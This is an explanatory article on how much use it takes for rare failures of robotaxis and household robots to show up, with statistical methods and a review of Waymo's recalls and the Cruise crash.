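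Public opposition to home robots is likely to be weaker at first than opposition to robotaxis. Robotaxis share the road with people who never agreed to them, while home robots work mostly out of sight, in the homes of people who chose to buy them. Visitors and children have less say, but they are unlikely to organise protests.

California's permits also require companies to report data, and much of what outsiders know about robotaxis comes from these reports. Waymo has to file its rides, miles and remote-assistance stops every quarter, so Hubbard could tell that driving was rising while rides were falling. Home robots could spread without such reports.

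## How much use does it take for a rare failure to show up?

A fleet needs to run for about three times the average interval between failures to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If a serious failure happens on average once in 10 million robot-hours, that means 30 million hours, or a year's work for 30,000 household robots that each run 1,000 hours a year. Proving that robots are safer than people at the same task can take dozens of times more use, unless the difference in safety is large.

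### The rule of three

Imagine dividing a fleet's total exposure, E, into a million short slices. If the failure rate is λ, each slice has a chance of about λE/1,000,000 of containing a failure. The chance that every slice is free of failures is (1 − λE/1,000,000) multiplied by itself a million times, which is almost exactly e^(−λE). So:

**chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−λE)**

Here λE is the expected number of failures. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a constant rate. The table applies it to a failure that happens once in 10 million hours, with robots that each work 1,000 hours a year.

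| Robots in use for a year | Expected failures (λE) | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 7,000 | 0.7 | 50% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 63,000 | 6.3 | 99.8% | 95% |

With 10,000 robots, one failure is expected in a year, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none. With 30,000, three are expected, and the chance of seeing at least one rises to 95%, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If it takes three failures to recognise a pattern, the fleet has to be about twice as large, or roughly 60,000 robots, to have a 95% chance of producing them in a year.

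This formula depends only on total exposure, so 360,000 robots would accumulate as much exposure in a month as 30,000 do in a year. On the central estimate, all the general-purpose robots now in use work about 4 million autonomous hours a year. At that rate they would need seven and a half years to reach 30 million hours, and very little of that work would be in homes. If only one failure in ten is recorded, it takes ten times as much exposure to produce a recorded failure.

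If a fleet has had no failures in exposure E, the same rule gives a 95% upper limit of 3/E on its failure rate, because a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of no failures. Even with no failures, a pilot of 1,250 hours, as long as Figure's at BMW, could therefore rule out only rates above one failure in about 420 hours.

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, and lists this as a 100% reduction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.35 such crashes per million miles, above the rate of 0.22 for human drivers there. So the Atlanta record alone can't rule out that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In Austin, 21 million miles without such a crash bring the limit down to 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17.

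### Why RAND gave three different mileages

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmarks were American drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the miles should establish | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
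|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*A clean record.* If F is the failure rate per mile and C the level of confidence, the distance is:

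**failure-free miles = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)**

With F at 1.09 per 100 million and C at 95%, this gives 275 million miles. This is the rule of three, 3/F, in another form. The distance is short because the test allows no deaths, which also makes the test very hard to pass. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles and would have only a 9% chance of none.

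*An estimate of the rate.* A count of x failures typically varies by about √x through chance alone, so the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. To estimate the rate to within a fraction δ at 95% confidence, the distance is:

**miles = (1.96/δ)² / λ**

For δ = 0.2, the numerator is 96, the number of deaths the fleet would have to be involved in. At the human rate, the fleet would reach that number after 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many miles.

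*A comparison with people.* If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the cars, the distance is:

**miles = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²**

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real improvement, at 80%. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts the distance to 5 billion miles, but the test would then have only a 50% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. Over the full 11 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the safer cars in about 99, a gap wide enough to stand out from chance. Smaller improvements narrow the gap quickly, so proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

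Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that self-driving cars were safe by test-driving them before release. A hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 500 years to cover enough miles for a comparison with human drivers.

Waymo has since driven much further than that fleet would have. It presumably passed 275 million rider-only miles in July 2026, but that proves nothing about deaths unless no one died in those miles. Its published totals count fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and imply about three through June. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need about 42 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles and about 53 to reach 11 billion. With 20,000 cars, it would need between six and nine years.

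For injuries, Waymo has already driven farther than every distance in the table. Its cars were in about 183 crashes with injuries through June, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. Crashes with serious injuries are much rarer, but the evidence on them is also strong, because Waymo's cars were in three and human drivers would have been in about 58. Detecting a large difference takes far fewer miles than detecting RAND's 20%. If robotaxis cut deaths by 80%, for example, about 580 million miles would probably be enough. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer would be convincing, and the safer fleet would have an 87% chance of staying that low.

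Such comparisons also need matching units. Waymo says the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. National statistics often count a crash once, however many vehicles it involves, and divide by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars. Comparing the two rates directly makes robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

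Derek Jones, a software engineer, has called the RAND study's estimate of centuries silly, because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. By Jones's calculation, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation. That is a separate question from whether cars already in mass operation have proved safe. Evidence about the safety of home robots will probably come from mass use, as Jones describes, because no regulator has to approve them first, and their owners will bear the risk while it accumulates.

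### What prior evidence adds

The RAND calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, finds this unrealistic, because no company would develop a car without taking many precautions, and these give some confidence in the car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian calculation can include that confidence. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

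Nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, and with few or no failures to learn from, an arbitrary choice of prior can decide the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a probability, θ, that the car meets an engineering goal, ε. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

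Suppose the claim is that the death rate is below p, and the car has driven n miles without a death. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only just worse than p, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. The odds that the claim is true are then:

**odds after driving = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)**

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and the goal at a hundredth of that rate. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to roughly double, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor starts out 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The last column in the table applies the same formula to household robots, with a limit of one serious failure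 per 10 million hours and a goal of one per billion.

| Confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Household robots for a year without a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |

At 50% prior confidence, the answer is almost the same as RAND's. At 95%, the car would need no test driving, because the assessor would already have assumed the conclusion. The method is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for the prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving, though knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes can.

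Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from simple safety systems that don't depend on machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can check these by conventional means. For a robot that cooks, a separate heat sensor that cuts off the stove might serve the same purpose. But stopping is not always safe for a household robot, such as when it is holding a pan of hot oil or helping someone down the stairs. There are also no earlier generations of home robots to learn from, so 10% looks more reasonable than 90% for now.

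With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for cars with failures. RAND's approach would require about 435 million. The conservative method's requirement rises so much because, in its worst case, a car that meets the goal is now almost perfect. A death in such a car would be nearly impossible, so seeing one removes most of the assessor's confidence that the car meets the goal. The exact distance depends on the death rate assumed for the safest possible car, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in a million billion miles.

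They also consider what happens when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death moves to a new city. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version. Each new household is a similar change for a home robot, so an assessor who is even slightly unsure whether experience carries over from other homes has to require much more of it.

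Prior confidence matters most for the strictest claims. Strigini recalls an argument that he and Bev Littlewood made in 1993 about airliners, which were supposed to have no more than one accident in a billion flight hours. Airliners flew so few hours before certification that this added almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had.

### Many kinds of failure at once

A household robot can fail in so many ways that some failure will appear early, even if each kind is very rare. The harder problem is knowing how many kinds have not yet been recorded.

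The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a surprisingly simple answer:

**chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds recorded exactly once / all recorded failures**

Suppose a company has recorded 200 failures, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The last failure recorded was of a new kind only if no other failure on the list is of the same kind. Any of the 200 could have come last, and 30 of them meet that condition, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 30 in 200, or 15%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have missed.

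A hypothetical fleet illustrates what the estimate predicts as use grows. Its robots can fail in 1,110 ways. Ten of these each happen once in 100,000 hours, a hundred each happen once in 10 million hours, and a thousand each happen once in a billion hours.

| Total robot-hours | Failures so far | Kinds seen | Chance that the next failure is new | Hours until the next new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
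| 1 million | 111 | 21 | 9% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 1,110 | 83 | 4% | 210,000 |
| 100 million | 11,100 | 205 | 0.8% | 1.1 million |
| 1 billion | 111,000 | 742 | 0.3% | 2.7 million |

After 10 million hours, about 47 kinds will have appeared exactly once, and 47 out of 1,110 is the 4% in the table. New kinds of failure can arrive more often even as this share falls from 9% to under 1%, because a larger fleet gets through its hours faster. A falling share therefore doesn't mean that the surprises are nearly over. If a thousand robots had worked for a year, about ten new kinds of failure would appear in their second year, compared with about 86 for a hundred thousand robots.

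Real AI systems also seem to have many rare kinds of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, studied about 5,000 sessions of AI agents writing software. An AI judge described what went wrong, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds of failure. They then drew sessions at random from the full set, including those without failures, and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a new kind. The chance was about 15% at the start, when every failure was new, and fell below 10% after about 3,000 sessions, a slow decline for that much testing.

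An ordinary confidence limit is valid only if the tester decides in advance when to look. A developer who checks a fleet every week and stops testing at the first good result will sometimes stop on a lucky week. Li and colleagues also constructed an upper limit that allows for repeated checks. In 97.3% of their trials, it stayed above the true value throughout. A regulator who reviews robot incidents every month would need a similar limit.

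Tracking many kinds of failure at once can also produce false alarms. If someone compares all 1,110 kinds with human rates and accepts a 5% chance of error each time, there could be about 55 false alarms even if the robots were no worse than people at anything.

All these estimates depend on what counts as a new kind of failure. If a robot leaves a burner on because a towel covers the knob, that could be a new kind or the dishcloth failure again. Li and colleagues suggest asking whether the fixes already in place would have prevented it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this kind of estimate from unseen situations to thinly covered ones, by estimating how much of a system's use falls in situations for which it has too little data to be reliable. That seems useful for robots, because a policy trained on two encounters with a gas stove is hardly better prepared than one trained on none.

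The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure harm. It counts a dropped sock and a house fire as one failure each, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot put an upper limit on the expected damage if an extremely unlikely failure could be arbitrarily bad. The rule of three is still useful for serious harm because it doesn't require a list of the kinds of failure. If no serious failure of any kind has happened in E hours, the combined rate of all serious failures is probably below 3/E per hour.

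### Near-misses as an early signal

Waiting for injuries is slow, and *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) argues that road safety needs methods that anticipate crashes instead of reacting to them. Near-misses are much more common. If a robot has 100 near-misses for every serious failure, 300 household robots have a 95% chance of at least one near-miss within a year, while it would take 30,000 robots to have the same chance of a serious failure. But estimating the rate of serious failures from near-misses requires knowing the ratio between the two, and nobody knows that ratio for a new kind of robot.

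Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a data set, offers a way to estimate how much use it takes for a rare failure to show up. As *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains, researchers measure how close each encounter came to a crash, fit a curve to the most dangerous ones, and extend the curve to the point of collision. On roads, a common measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles hit each other if neither changes course.

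The same method could work for a robot that carries hot pans past people. Suppose that in 100,000 hours it comes within 40 centimetres of someone 1,000 times, within 30 centimetres 100 times and within 20 centimetres 10 times. The number falls by a factor of ten with each 10 centimetres. If that pattern continued, the robot would come within 10 centimetres of someone once in 100,000 hours and touch someone once in a million hours. The fleet's operator could therefore estimate how often the robots would burn people before anyone had been burned.

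The weak point is the assumption that the pattern continues. The robot might slow down when someone is very close, which would make contact rarer than the curve implies. Or a person that close might block its camera, which would make contact more common. A curve fitted to one type of danger also can't be expected to predict another. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* warns that most such studies of roads cover only encounters between vehicles and leave out near-misses with kerbs and barriers.

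*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied the method to sensor data from Waymo's cars, using the shortest time to collision in each encounter between two vehicles. Robots also carry cameras and other sensors, so their makers could collect similar data without waiting for anyone to file a report.

Language models provide a better test of how far ahead such forecasts can reach, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt in a set was to produce harmful instructions, including prompts that usually failed to. They fitted a straight line to the risks of the ten most dangerous prompts, on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict the risk of the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict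 the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that close is much better than no warning. Across all settings for this test, the forecasts were within that margin 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

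Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in real use come from the same source as test prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for new prompts, but its test set and "deployment" set both came from a single collection of 7,725 prompts. These results support forecasting from a small number of cases to a large number of similar ones, but they give little reason to trust forecasts for real kitchens based on test kitchens. Repeating the same scene thousands of times with a physical robot is also expensive, so developers would probably have to do it in simulation.

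Some failures have no obvious near-miss. A robot that mistakes a lit burner for an unlit one doesn't hesitate or swerve, and its log may look the same as the log of a successful task. The lit burner can be counted as a near-miss for a kitchen fire, but only if something other than the robot's own judgement detects it.

### When failures cluster

Assuming a constant failure rate is convenient but inaccurate. Robots fail more in some places than in others, and an average can hide this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin.

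The Austin figure was probably due to chance, because the sample was small and Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Differences between types of crash look more reliable. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in intersection collisions, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Suppose household robots average one serious failure per 10 million hours, but all the failures happen in the 1% of homes with an unusual type of stove. In those homes the rate is one per 100,000 hours. If 30,000 robots go to a representative mix of homes, about 300 will have the stove, and the chance of at least one failure in a year is still 95%. But if the first buyers all live in new houses with modern kitchens, 30 million hours could pass without a failure, and the rule of three would give a low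 limit that applies only to homes like theirs.

Small trials are especially likely to miss such homes. A test in 30 randomly chosen homes, the number Figure used, would have a 74% chance of including none with the stove, no matter how many hours the robot spent in each. A 95% chance of including at least one takes 300 homes, by the rule of three applied to homes instead of hours.

Failures can also cluster in time, perhaps because a heatwave or a holiday creates the same hazard in several homes. If they come in batches of five, the same average failure rate produces only a fifth as many batches, so a fleet would need five times the exposure, or 150,000 robots for a year, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one batch. But five similar failures in a week would be much easier to recognise as a pattern than five spread over a year.

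When failures cluster, developers who know where to look can find them with less testing. In homes with the unusual stove, 300,000 robot-hours would give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a hundredth of the hours needed across the whole fleet. A company could run that test in a year with 300 robots in kitchens built for the purpose. On the central estimate, all the home robots now in use would together take almost seven years to work that many hours, even if every one were in a home with that stove.

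## How large was the robotaxi fleet when its failures came to light?

Waymo has issued six recalls of its driving software, the smallest covering 444 cars and the largest 3,871. Five came within about ten weeks of the first known event. The other, for collisions with gates and chains, took almost two and a half years, even though those collisions were fairly frequent.

A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and can change their software or maps remotely, so a recall rarely interrupts its service. The table lists the six recalls and the crash that ended driverless service at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit.

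| Failure | First known event | Known events | Cars recalled | Total miles by then | Who noticed | Days until fix reached the cars | Days until recall decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 4 Dec 2022 | 16 collisions | 1,212 | under 1 million | Waymo, then NHTSA | 704 to 753 | 879 |
| Pedestrian dragged (Cruise) | 2 Oct 2023 | 1 | 950 | about 5 million | Cruise, regulators later | fleet withdrawn after 24 | about 36 |
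| Towed truck | 11 Dec 2023 | 2 collisions | 444 | about 9 million | Waymo | 9 to 32 | 58 |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 1 collision | 672 | about 19 million | Waymo | 8 to 16 | 15 |
| School buses | 22 Sept 2025 | 12 citations | 3,067 | about 124 million | Waymo, news media, a school district | 44 to 56 | 71 |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 13 entries | 3,871 | about 227 million | Waymo | 66 to 79 | 58 |
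| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 1 | 3,791 | about 232 million | Waymo | same day (temporary limits) | 4 |

Waymo's dates and counts come from the company's filings, and its mileages are estimates based on its published totals. Where the table gives a range of days, the fix reached the first cars on the earlier day and the last cars on the later one.

The number of cars recalled is only a rough guide to the size of the fleet when a failure first occurred. The gates recall covered 1,212 cars, but Waymo's fleet was much smaller in December 2022. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, it estimated that 2,000 cars were involved (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo later recalled 3,067.

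### Failures that a single encounter revealed

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car behind it misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo told the police that day and NHTSA four days later, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) shows that new software began reaching the 444 affected cars nine days after the collisions. The two collisions are best treated as one event when estimating a failure rate, because both cars ran the same software and met the same truck.

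The pole recall also began with a single minor collision, in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold: the pole stood within the road with no hard edge mapped in front of it, the car's perception system gave it a low damage score, it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around. If each condition held in one of every 50 encounters with a pole, independently of the others, all four would occur together about once in 6 million encounters.

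The car was pulling over when it hit the pole. In Safe Autonomy's post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), the safety researcher Philip Koopman bets that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, millions of miles of ordinary driving would hardly have tested for this failure.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* places the event in San Antonio. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the company was still developing a permanent remedy in May.

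In all three cases, one encounter was enough to reveal the failure because the company could reconstruct what its cars had detected and done. An outsider reading a short crash report would have learned that a car hit a pole, but probably not that the map lacked an edge.

### Failures that kept happening

Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. NHTSA knew of seven collisions by then. Waymo began rolling out the main update in November, and the last listed collision came in December, before the whole fleet had the update.

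Waymo decided on the recall in May 2025, four months after finishing the update to its cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reports that the fleet had over 1,500 cars by then. Anyone relying on recall notices would have learned of the problem 29 months after the first collision. More driving would not have shortened the delay much, because Waymo already had repeated collisions to study. The problem probably seemed less urgent because the collisions happened at low speeds and injured no one.

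The freeway failures mostly happened in groups. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five that did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

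All 13 entries happened on three days, so they are much weaker evidence about the failure rate than 13 unrelated events would be. The April measures didn't end the problem because they dealt with closures planned in advance, and in May cars entered construction zones in a different way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June, eight days before it began sending out new software.

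### The school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side. While these are active, drivers generally have to stop so that children can cross. Waymo's cars would stop or slow down for a bus but sometimes drove on too early.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the failure arose when a software update interacted with an existing design rule. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025 and installed on most of the fleet by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus and drive off to make room. Because the update introduced this failure, the more than 100 million miles driven earlier were little evidence of whether it would occur.

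That explanation may be incomplete. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, has videos of violations going back to the first week of classes in August. If the dates are right, some violations happened before the new software was in wide use and a month before the first event in Waymo's filing.

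That first listed event was on 22 September, when Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side while children were getting off. A news report about the Atlanta car prompted NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and it concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

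The Atlanta incident also led Austin's school district to review video from its bus cameras, and it found about one and a half Waymo violations a week. The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 that none of its drivers had reported a Waymo car passing a bus, so the reported share of these violations was zero before the review.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the changes made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Austin ISD disagreed, and its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road.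 The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined.

Those five violations don't show that the finished update failed, because they happened before it reached the last cars on 17 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations to between 19 August and 14 November. Better evidence comes from the four later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

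There were five violations in roughly five and a half weeks of school after the update, compared with eight expected at the earlier rate. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in six, so Austin's numbers alone aren't enough to show whether the update helped.

The January incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. Home robots that depend on remote experts could fail in the same way, and better perception wouldn't prevent it if the robot still followed an expert's wrong answer.

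FOX 7 quotes the district's police as saying that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a bus did not receive a second ticket. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is partly unfair, because the company has many cars and so many more chances to offend. But the comparison does reflect a real difference in how mistakes are corrected. A ticket may change only the behavior of the driver who receives it, while a software fix applies to every Waymo car at once, so the whole fleet keeps making the mistake if the fix is poor.

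Another violation followed on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the software update had been an adequate fix. In Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency says most of the incidents it had identified came after that update was complete. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

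A majority of incidents after the fix shows that the behaviour continued, but the fix may still have made it less frequent. Waymo's cars drove about 36 million miles between the start of Austin's school year and 17 November, and about 105 million more by the end of May. If the fix had cut the rate per mile by two-thirds, there would still have been about as many incidents after it as before. Others could calculate the improvement only if NHTSA published its counts, and preferably also the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus.

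### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, as it was designed to do after such a crash. It dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

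Cruise's fleet had driven about five million miles without drivers. The following month, the company recalled 950 cars and estimated in its filing that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one such crash within five million miles was between 5% and 39%. Cruise may have been unlucky to have the crash so early, or its estimate may have been too optimistic.

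Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, when its staff began meeting regulators. They relied on video of the crash to show what had happened and did not mention that the car had moved again with the woman underneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended at the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that staff had meant to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

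The department learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise resumed some driving in 2024 with humans behind the wheel, before General Motors ended its funding.

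A single crash revealed this failure to Cruise, and its engineers had the information they needed within hours. Regulators learned of it later only because the company didn't tell them. A larger fleet would have produced more crashes, but it would not have helped regulators because it would not have changed what Cruise chose to disclose.

### Why crash rates did not reveal these failures

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction.

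Critics have questioned how fair the comparison is, partly because Waymo publishes many of the studies itself. The IIHS result largely addresses this concern, because the insurer-funded institute did its own analysis. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

Another objection is that average human drivers are an easy benchmark, since they include people who are drunk or driving old cars. In the Swiss Re study, the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with recent models with modern safety features. That comparison accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers. A sober, careful driver would be harder to beat, and would be the right benchmark for such a driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive. The average driver is the better benchmark for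 a city that wants fewer injuries, provided that robotaxis replace average drivers.

People also fail to report many minor crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The result for serious injuries depends much less on this assumption, because few serious crashes go unreported.

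Waymo's choice of roads and weather is harder to correct for. The company weights human crash rates by the areas where its cars drive, which makes the comparison with human drivers fairer. But its temporary remedy for the flood recall was to keep cars off certain roads when flooding was likely. If such limits reduce crashes, part of the improvement over human drivers comes from leaving the most dangerous driving to people.

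Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a low average rate of harm would not be enough, even if no one disputed it. A company could reduce total harm while its cars drove negligently in certain situations, or put more of the remaining risk on a vulnerable group such as children. Waymo's school bus incidents are a good example. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully fix the problem.

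Waymo's overall crash rate is low mainly because its cars avoid common human mistakes, such as running red lights or driving into cross traffic. A serious defect can leave that rate almost unchanged. Suppose the cars had a defect that injured someone once every 10 million miles. By June 2026, it would have added about 27 injury crashes to the roughly 183 that Waymo's cars had, and the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would have been 79% instead of 82%. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would probably not notice the defect.

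The failures behind Waymo's recalls were even harder to see in injury statistics, because the filings describe 19 minor collisions but no injuries. Passing a stopped school bus can kill a child who is in the way, but it usually causes no crash, so a fleet could do it hundreds of times and still have an excellent crash record.

### How much driving each failure needed

Dividing the miles driven by the number of separate events gives a rough failure rate for five of the cases. The towed truck counts as one event. The ranges are wide because a single event could be bad luck or the first of many.

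| Failure | Separate events | Miles driven | Average miles per event | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 16 | 47 million | 2.9 million | 1.8 to 5.1 million |
| Pedestrian dragged (Cruise) | 1 | 5 million | 5 million | 0.9 to 200 million |
| Towed truck | 1 | 9 million | 9 million | 1.6 to 360 million |
| Utility pole | 1 | 19 million | 19 million | 3.4 to 750 million |
| Flooded roads | 1 | 232 million | 232 million | 42 million to 9 billion |

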